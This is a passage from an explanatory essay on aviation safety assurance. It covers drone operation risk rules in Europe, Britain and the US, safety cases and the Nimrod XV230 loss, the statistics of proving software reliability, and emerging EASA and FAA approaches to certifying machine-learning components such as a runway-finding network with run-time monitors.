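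The United Kingdom has its own adaptation, the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. The text that applied before an amendment due on 1 October 2026 has the same tables for ground risk and SAIL but treats air risk more cautiously. Most British countryside lies under uncontrolled airspace, where light aircraft may fly low without a radio or any device that broadcasts their position. The regulator therefore starts at ARC-c there, even below 500 feet. In Britain, the farm drone would need SAIL 2 if the pilot kept it in sight, which lowers the air risk by one class, and SAIL 4 otherwise. An operator can also use local evidence to argue for a lower air risk class.

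The European and British rules also differ on how precisely an authorisation must define where the drone may fly. Under EASA's guidance, a national regulator may grant an authorisation without naming specific locations if the operator has adequate procedures for choosing them. The British regulator allows this only when the pilot can see the drone. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, it lists the approved volumes of airspace in the authorisation, much as the FAA lists an airline's airports.

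In the United States, most commercial drones can't fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes it as a move away from a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". The rule would cover uses such as deliveries, farming and inspections, but not carrying people. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would have to fly at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites within FAA-approved boundaries. As in SORA, population density would affect which authorisation an operator needed.

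Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). It then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

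The main dispute is over who should give way. Under the FAA's proposal, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft using airports, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. The FAA's proposal would make the drone cheaper but its safety more dependent on other people's equipment and eyesight. Pilots may struggle to see a small drone in time to yield, and the Potomac collision showed that they can easily miss even an airliner.

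### Three objections

Operators complain that the scoring is coarse. If the drone in the example could fly at 36 metres per second instead of 35, it would move into the column for eight-metre drones, and the farm flight would go from SAIL II to SAIL III. The consultancy Egis reports that the operator FlyingBasket identified another problem. A finer population map can raise the score, because SORA uses the highest density anywhere below the flight. Suppose 30 people live in one hamlet in an otherwise empty square kilometre. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the density is 30 people per square kilometre, and the three-metre drone needs SAIL III. On a map with 200-metre squares, the whole hamlet falls in one square, the density there is 750, and the drone needs SAIL V and a type certificate.

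EASA's guidance deals with part of this by recommending a square size for each flight height and letting operators submit better population data or calculate the area a crash would affect. The operator can also fly around the hamlet. Some coarseness is reasonable, since a finer calculation would need accurate crash rates, which aren't available for a new drone.

A more serious weakness is that the scores are based on less evidence than the ETOPS limits. Anyone with the fleet data can check whether engines meet the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. The SORA objectives come from what EASA calls the experience of many experts, and the British regulator assumes that an operator who follows the method meets the safety target. The regulator is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind that target. SORA helps regulators treat similar flights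 alike, but it is weaker evidence that either flight in the example meets the target of one death per million hours.

Operators may also lack information they need about the drone. They are responsible for all 17 objectives, but EASA expects the designer to produce some or all of the evidence for 11 of them. A company that buys a drone from a shop can write its own procedures and train its pilots, but it can't reconstruct how the manufacturer tested the flight software. EASA says only that the designer "may choose to share" such evidence. At SAIL I to III, a statement from the designer may solve the problem, but an operator whose supplier refuses to give one can do little except buy another drone.

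Regulators have responded by bringing back approvals for machines, in a limited form. For SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA. The British regulator can give a drone configuration a "SAIL Mark" certificate, which any operator can cite. With these approvals, operators don't each have to prove the same things about the same drone. The approvals resemble the reusable guarantees for car motors because they cover the design up to a stated level of risk, and the operator still has to show that its own flight falls within that level.

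The last objection is that demanding operations need certified aircraft anyway, so approving the operation only adds paperwork. SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, and any flight with a ground risk class above 7 leaves SORA for the certified category. The objection fairly describes the city flight without a parachute, but even there the certificate is not enough, since the operator must still meet every objective for its crew, procedures and maintenance at the highest grade. The farm operator, who may be flying the same model, avoids a certification process that would do little to protect the few people below.

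The objection does identify a limit. An operation can make up for an unreliable machine only if something else prevents a failure from doing harm, such as an empty field or a tested parachute. Nothing in mid-ocean provides that protection, so ETOPS still has to limit engine shutdowns.

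## How much can be shown before operation begins?

An ETOPS approval depends partly on how the engines have performed in service. A new aircraft has no such record, and an old aircraft's record may come from conditions very different from those on a new route. Someone still has to decide whether to allow the first passenger flight. In several British industries, the operator has to use a safety case to justify starting operation.

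The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The manual draws heavily on Tim Kelly of the University of York, who separates the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim might be that an aircraft's brakes can stop it on a wet runway, and the evidence might be test results. The argument explains why those tests are relevant, for instance because the runway was as wet and the aircraft as heavy as they will be in service. Kelly thinks engineers often neglect the argument and give the regulator only the evidence. He also holds that any argument that a system is safe must specify how and where people will use it.

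### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear operators have had to produce safety cases since 1965. Most other workplaces followed detailed rules. The government added to these rules after accidents but could not keep them up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead and left employers to work out how to meet them.

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety themselves. He described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and wanted operators to keep discussing it with the regulator instead of just writing it once. His recommendations led to 1992 regulations requiring safety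 cases for offshore installations.

In civil aviation, manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each make part of the safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may patrol the sea one year and fly over a war the next, so the authority wants one person to be responsible for a single safety case covering the aircraft, its people and its surroundings. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority does ask airports and air traffic control providers for safety cases, and its *CAP 760* (2010) sets out a seven-step process that begins with a description of the system and ends with the written case.

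### A small case for flights to Kathmandu

Suppose the airline from the first section claims that its twin-engine airliners are acceptably safe for daytime flights into Kathmandu, below a stated weight and temperature. A much-shortened case might include these claims:

| Subject | Claim | Role in the argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A part | Each engine shuts down no more than 0.02 times per 1,000 hours | Engine failures among the mountains will be rare | Service records for the engine type |
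| The design | On one engine, the aircraft can climb clear of the terrain from any point on the approach | An engine failure need not cause a crash | Flight-test data and a survey of the escape route |
| Procedures | The crew will follow the escape route at once | The climb is enough only on the right heading | Captains' qualifications, simulator checks and flight data |

If each arrival includes ten minutes in which an engine failure would force the crew onto the escape route, the chance of that happening is:

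2 engines × 1/6 hour × 1/50,000 = 1 in 150,000

An airline with ten arrivals a day would expect it about once in 41 years. That is too often to rely on the engines alone, so the case also needs the claims about design and procedures.

The engine records would be just as useful for the coastal route, but the terrain survey would not. If the airline started using a heavier version of the aircraft, the design claim might become false even if the engines stayed as reliable. Some of the evidence for the procedures also depends on work that people have to keep doing. The Military Aviation Authority points out that pilots' logbooks are good evidence of recent practice only if supervisors regularly check them.

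### What failure-free hours can show

Engineers can test the claim about the engines' shutdown rate. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, they would expect about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine hours, so a much worse engine would soon stand out. They can't test a claim about a catastrophic failure condition this way, because the rules allow one only about once in a billion flight hours.

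Suppose a fleet flies n hours without a catastrophic failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of a failure-free run of that length is e^(−λn). An engineer who wants 95% confidence can rule out any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is given by:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours of flight. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. They would also have to fly in representative conditions, without any design change that might affect the result.

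Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several ways to shorten software testing. Running many copies at once doesn't help enough. If the software fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Engineers could instead fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after researchers removed the first bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running tests faster than real time could work for a system that handles one input a day, but flight controls handle ten or more a second.

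Engineers use redundancy to avoid this problem in hardware. Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy can't do the same for software, because nobody can show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently. Two teams may misunderstand the same difficult case. To establish that their programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as they would need to test one program.

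*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who starts with no particular view of the failure rate and then sees a million failure-free hours should expect only an even chance of another million without a failure.

Later researchers asked how much it would help to have better prior evidence. Rushby linked formal proofs about software to its reliability, and Pike described this as the first such attempt he knew of. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) showed how to combine the probability that a program has no faults with a record of failure-free operation, while making pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

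Suppose the way engineers developed and checked a piece of software makes an assessor 90% sure that it contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If it does contain one, the assessor assumes the failure rate that would make the prediction worst. After a million failure-free hours, the chance of a catastrophic failure in the next million is at most about 2.6%, instead of 50%. But over the next 100 million hours the limit is about 9.5%, barely below the assessor's initial 10% chance of a fault.

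Evidence gathered before operation is therefore more useful for justifying a cautious start than for predicting a fleet's safety over its whole life. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops this idea for self-driving cars. In this approach, the operator starts on a small scale and expands as it accumulates experience without failures.

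The assessor still needs a good reason for the initial 90%. A proof that the program meets its specification isn't enough, since the landing software at Warsaw met its specification. The record of other programs developed to the same standard is relevant only if the new program resembles them.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Regulators have approved some of the most demanding systems without such proof of reliability. According to *Design for Validation*, the British regulator's head of avionics admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

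### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in the air before a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

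The government commissioned an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling through a valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the fuselage, seeped into the bay and ignited on a hot-air duct. If so, the valve and the duct had both worked as designed. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling, which would have been a component failure. Investigators could not be certain because most of the wreckage had disappeared.

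Three design decisions created the hazard. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack that drew hot air from the duct in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. A zonal analysis can reveal this kind of problem.

The safety case should have been a chance to find it. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, prepared most of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. This took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

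Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That reasoning was weak. Even 500,000 flying hours without a catastrophic fire would have ruled out only rates above about one in 170,000 hours. Many of those hours would also have been poor evidence, because they came before air-to-air refuelling became a permanent feature or before the fleet was used heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

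The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors in the case:

| What the writers stated or left out | What was true of the aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| The area had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some sections had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
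| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |
| They did not identify the danger from the fuel valve ahead of the bay | Earlier refuelling had shown that fuel could escape there and re-enter the fuselage |

A crew member or mechanic could probably have corrected several of these statements, but almost nobody at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

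The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work became a "tick-box" exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard involving the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed the fire risk as tolerable.

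The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that financial goals had drawn attention away from airworthiness. He also judged that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since the people preparing the safety case only needed to check their statements against the aircraft and its service records.

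### Arguing that a system is safe

Leveson thinks failures like this are partly due to the nature of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. An engineer who has to argue that a duct is safe will look for reasons to think it is cool enough, while one doing a hazard analysis starts by asking how it could cause a fire. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

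Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, similarly criticises military safety cases, listing twelve shortcomings, including excessive length, obscure language and a lack of input from operators. He also calls them "self-fulfilling prophesies". He is wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing an argument as a tree with the main claim at the top, because the writer begins with the claim that the system is safe and may choose the rest of the argument to fit. He has seen drawings yards long whose complexity gave people false comfort.

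He nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", bring the work back from contractors and give front-line crews and mechanics a major role. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised engineers to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and to identify where more work is necessary.

Kelly (2011) also explains that replacing safety cases with a list of rules would not remove the underlying problem, because engineers make assumptions and judgements under any form of certification, and developers know more about their product than the regulator does. If developers write out the argument, a critic can see their assumptions and challenge them. He warns elsewhere that this works only if the reviewers are skilled enough.

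The 737 MAX supports Kelly's view that confirmation bias isn't peculiar to safety cases, because Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond survived a conventional safety assessment. But the Nimrod safety case also put false statements in writing, and the independent adviser did not read them. Leveson's criticism is most useful as advice to look for hazards before anyone drafts a claim of safety, and to choose reviewers who have no stake in approving the result.

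### Keeping the argument true in service

A safety case is valid only while people use and maintain the aircraft as its writers assumed, so someone has to keep checking those assumptions. For the flights to Kathmandu, the airline could track the engine shutdown rate, count approaches that were too high or too fast, and look for new masts along the escape route. It could also decide in advance what results would make it change or stop the flights, and who would be responsible for that.

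Service data can refute a bad assumption much faster than they can confirm a good one. The Nimrod safety case assumed one leak in a million flying hours. At that rate, the fleet would have had one leak in a century if it flew 10,000 hours a year. It had 30 in 1988, which was enough to show that the figure was wrong. Serious incidents can also expose a mistake. The hot-air duct on one Nimrod ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

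In civil aviation, airworthiness directives help keep the safety argument true. An order to inspect a part produces new evidence about a doubtful claim, while a new operating limit restricts the flights to which the claim applies. This depends on the regulator receiving the evidence, and several reports of broken bearings on the MD-11 never reached the FAA.

Changes to the aircraft or its use also require a review. The AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that engineers will probably need to repeat the zonal analysis of a whole aircraft after a modification or long service. When commanders want to use an aircraft for a new kind of mission, the Military Aviation Authority expects them to test the existing argument against the new conditions and find more evidence if the argument no longer holds.

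*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes automating some of this by linking the claims in a safety case to data from operation, so that engineers can see when new data weaken a claim and respond. If the shutdown rate of the engines used for Kathmandu rose above its limit, for example, the airline could immediately find every claim that relied on that limit being met. But software can monitor only the assumptions that someone has recorded. It could not have warned the Nimrod's engineers about fuel running along the fuselage unless someone had first identified that danger.

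### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, reports that major accidents kept happening in the North Sea oil industry but stopped after safety cases became compulsory. Whether they stopped depends on which accidents are counted, because in 2009 a helicopter bringing workers back from a platform crashed into the North Sea, killing 16 people.

The record for platforms alone is also hard to interpret. If platforms had previously suffered a disaster once every ten years on average, and safety had not improved, there would still have been a 5.5% chance of none in the 29 years between the regulations and Zotov's article. The absence of disasters suggests that the risk has fallen, but we can't tell from it whether the regulations were the cause, because companies also changed their equipment and working practices after Piper Alpha.

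The railways are a less encouraging example. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Haddon-Cave recounts evidence Cullen heard about railway safety cases. Outside consultants had written some of them, which a senior railway inspector called "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

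McDermid and colleagues say that the approach has worked well in aerospace and healthcare, but this is a judgement by specialists, not a measurement. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* says that to get better evidence, researchers would need to establish what people need from a safety case, explain how preparing one is supposed to meet those needs, and find a way to measure whether it does. Since major accidents are rare, they could start by giving several teams the same design with known hazards and comparing how many each team finds with and without a safety case.

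## Machine learning as a part of an aircraft

The main reason to trust new software before it flies is how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. That is a weaker reason to trust a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Suppose a manufacturer wants a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image and shows the crew where it is. Engineers can't write rules for what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so they train a network on labelled images.

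*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains how this undermines development assurance. In ordinary software, an auditor can trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this with a network's weights because people can't interpret them individually. Software testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, since a line that has never run may hide a mistake. In a network, a single image exercises every artificial neuron to some degree, so testers can reach 100% coverage with one test and learn almost nothing from it.

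The requirements are also a problem, because "find the runway" is easy to write, but the training images determine what the network treats as a runway. If every runway in them has visible white markings, the network may miss one under snow, although nobody decided that it should. Because a network gives consistent answers to similar images, it also repeats its mistakes.

### The same network in more fog

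Suppose tests show that the landing aid puts the runway in the wrong place on 1 in 10,000 clear approaches and 1 in 100 foggy ones. These figures are invented for illustration. If a fraction f of approaches are foggy, the overall error rate is:

(1 − f) × 1/10,000 + f × 1/100

| Share of approaches in fog | Errors per 10,000 approaches |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 6 |
| 20% | 21 |

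If an airline moved its aircraft from a region where 1% of approaches are foggy to one where 20% are, the same network would make about ten times as many errors. If the manufacturer had promised no more than 5 errors per 10,000 approaches, the promise would hold only where fewer than about 4% of approaches were foggy.

The average also doesn't show the risk on a particular flight. A crew landing in fog faces a 1 in 100 chance of an error no matter how rare fog is at that airport. Taking more pictures may not help, because fog that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake as the first.

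Testing can easily miss this. If 1% of approaches are in fog, a trial of 10,000 includes only 100 foggy ones. Even if the network got all 100 right, engineers could rule out only error rates above about 3% in fog, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free flying hours. To learn much more, they would have to deliberately test more approaches in fog.

### What EASA proposes

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its non-binding concept paper on AI, which sets out its thinking on possible future rules. According to EASA (2026), the main additions are advanced automation, reinforcement learning (in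 which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge).

EASA sorts uses of AI by how much authority people give the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the levels in the new draft, and the table below applies them to the landing aid. The examples are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | Division of authority | Possible use of the runway-finding network |
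| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded images after the flight |
| 1A | The AI improves what a person perceives | Outlining the runway on a display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose what to do | Recommending that the crew abandon the approach |
| 2A | The AI acts to help a person reach a goal, and the person can override it | Steering towards the runway the crew selected |
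| 2B | The person and the AI pursue a shared goal and share their picture of the situation | Replanning an approach with the crew and flying part of it |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a distant person steps in when alerted | Landing a drone with a remote pilot on call |
| 3B | The AI has full authority and no person is involved | Landing a drone that nobody is supervising |

The same network could be used in every row, so the level describes how people use the network. A separate assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do. Outlining the runway for a crew who are also following their instruments may need only moderate assurance, while landing an airliner in fog would need the strictest.

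EASA accepts that nobody can check a network's response to every possible image. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, EASA asks developers to declare the conditions the system is built for. The operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in finer detail for the AI part. For the landing aid, the operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in at least five kilometres of visibility. The operational design domain would add conditions that affect the camera image, such as the angle of the sun, water on the lens and worn runway markings.

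EASA calls these domains a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't say which rule produced an output can at least show that the output occurred within the declared conditions. This is useful for ruling out fog, but someone still has to think of every condition that matters. Testing the conditions together is also hard, because ten conditions with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators have not specified tools or methods for meeting EASA's objectives, and that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the operation into requirements for learning.

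### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute for tracing code is learning assurance, a set of planned checks meant to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with inputs it has not seen before, and tolerate small disturbances such as noise in an image. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the objectives in the concept paper's second issue, from March 2024. For the landing aid, they would work roughly like this:

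- Engineers define what the images must cover, then check that they are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the declared conditions.
- They record the data and the training run behind each version of the network, so that an auditor can investigate an odd result.
- They measure performance on separate images that reflect real operation, and set a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new ones.
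- They freeze the network and show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's smaller computer has not degraded its behaviour.

The last check involves more than the network. If the manufacturer later changes the aircraft's computer, engineers must work out which evidence still applies. A good laboratory score therefore does not even establish that the installed network will give the same answers.

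Learning assurance works best against mistakes that someone can look for, such as wrong labels or too few foggy images, and less well against conditions missing from both the domain and the data. If the engineers never thought of snow-covered markings, their training and test images may include none, and the network will pass without being tested on them.

### People who supervise the network

EASA also has requirements for the people who use the system. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants that person to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover when it goes wrong. It suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question would also have been worth asking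 about Boeing's assumption of how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.

Users may trust a system too much or too little, and EASA's main remedy is to fit the explanation to the person receiving it. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the network reached a result. A crew two minutes from landing needs to know that glare has made the runway outline unreliable, early enough to respond.

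With advanced automation, this kind of supervision becomes harder or disappears. As alternatives, the June draft proposes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors in place of a person. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong points out that under remote oversight, a person may be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it. A remote pilot alerted five seconds before touchdown would be in that position.

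The draft also includes credit for a "net safety benefit". Regulators have traditionally certified equipment by assessing what happens when it fails, giving no credit for accidents it prevents. If a manufacturer can show that its AI makes operations safer overall, EASA would let the manufacturer meet an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case.

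The reasoning is sensible if the landing aid would replace only a tired crew's eyesight. But the benefit depends on where airlines use the aid. At an airport with good radio guidance, it might prevent very few accidents and still cause some. Reducing the checks on the network would then depend on a claim about operations that may not hold for the next customer.

None of this is law yet. The rules are part of rulemaking task RMT.0742. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that public comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had reported that it would come in 2026. Comments on the June draft closed on 12 August.

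### The FAA starts from individual projects

The FAA (2024) released its own roadmap for AI safety in August. EASA is writing general guidance first, while the FAA prefers to work within its existing rules and learn from applications as they arrive. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA will begin with learned AI, and it also wants to start with functions that can do little harm.

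One such function came from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. It recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needed a lot of computing power. The function has development assurance level D, the lowest level that still requires checks, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. They then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules and recorded this in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions that existing guidance does not answer.

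According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agreed method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's standards for individual articles. Of the cases here, this comes closest to assuring a network as a component. It was possible largely because pilots can easily ignore a poor recommendation, so we can infer little from it about a network that steers the aircraft.

The FAA is also more interested than EASA in measuring the finished network. It has described six characteristics for which manufacturers should set requirements and provide evidence:

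| Characteristic | What engineers would establish for the landing aid |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely its answers match the labelled runway positions |
| Behaviour | What it does inside its design domain, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How far off it is likely to be on new approaches |
| Confidence | How strong the statistical support for its answers is |
| Sensitivity | How much its answer moves when the image changes slightly |
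| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all the valid inputs |

This emphasis makes sense for modest targets. About 30,000 representative approaches without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testing can't confirm a rate of 1 in a billion for a network or for ordinary software, so measurement can't replace evidence about the process where a mistake would be catastrophic. Even for modest targets, the approaches have to be representative, which depends on how much fog the customer encounters.

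*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

### A joint standard, still in draft

Manufacturers don't want to prove the same thing in two different ways. For ordinary software they rely on a standard that both regulators accept, and since 2019 a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been trying to write one for machine learning. The document, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", which engineers assure before fitting it into the rest of the system.

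SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. That edition goes no higher than level C, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes security and human factors. Before the November proposal, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA would also refuse networks at levels A and B at first. Both limits would exclude a network that steered an airliner to the runway in fog with no other protection.

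The presentation states the component view in an unusually pure form: "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The fog example shows why this definition is inadequate. A network can stay below its error threshold in the test and exceed it at the next airport, and an error that is harmless on a display may be fatal in an autopilot. The committee's method is better than its definition because it still requires a functional hazard assessment for the aircraft, derives the network's requirements from the system, and leaves the existing system-level standards in place.

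The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. It aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on human factors and security have the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

Even if the standard is published, the FAA and EASA may not accept it. The FAA is concerned that it focuses on how engineers develop a network and includes too little about evaluating the result. EASA wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that the two agencies' leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation together.

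### A monitor that limits the damage

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its errors, an approach called run-time assurance. A monitor, simple enough to verify by ordinary methods, checks the network's output or its effect on the aircraft. If either exceeds a limit, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to a backup, which may be a simpler program, a fixed manoeuvre or the crew. The sensor comparison in Boeing's revised MCAS is a similar precaution in conventional software.

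For the landing aid, the monitor could compare the network's runway position with one calculated from satellite navigation and a stored map. Suppose the calculated position is accurate to within 30 metres, and the monitor rejects any network position more than 50 metres from it. If the network outlines a taxiway 200 metres to the side of the runway instead, the monitor will remove the outline and signal the crew to abandon the approach. It will do this whether fog, snow or a fault in the training data caused the mistake, so engineers don't have to predict the cause.

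The monitor will not catch an error of ten metres. If it could, the aircraft could navigate by the monitor and would not need the network. Engineers therefore have to show that the aircraft can tolerate the errors the monitor misses. They can, for example, require the crew to see the runway themselves before descending below a certain height.

The monitor also must not fail on the same occasions as the network. If it judges the sharpness of the same camera image, fog might cause both to fail. There has to be a safe backup, and the monitor has to act while there is still time for the backup to work. An airliner with enough fuel can climb away and try again, but if it is short of fuel and every nearby airport is in fog, abandoning the approach may only postpone the problem. If the monitor is too strict, crews will abandon good approaches and may learn to ignore it.

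Cofer and colleagues demonstrated this arrangement on an aircraft taxiing task in work published in 2020. A neural network guided the aircraft along the ground using camera images. They surrounded the network with several different kinds of monitor, following an ASTM standard for bounding the behaviour of complex aircraft functions, and used mathematical methods to generate critical parts of the safety software. They reported that the system stayed safe even when the network was defective. This is good evidence that the design can work, but taxiing is forgiving because an aircraft on the ground can stop, and the demonstration did not establish a failure rate.

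In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, written with Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing's Spanish arm, Neophytides (2026) recommends run-time monitoring and considers a predictable fallback necessary however well the AI performs. For a function like the landing aid, this is probably the most useful single precaution, because it protects against undiscovered mistakes in the training data.

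### Network, aircraft or operation

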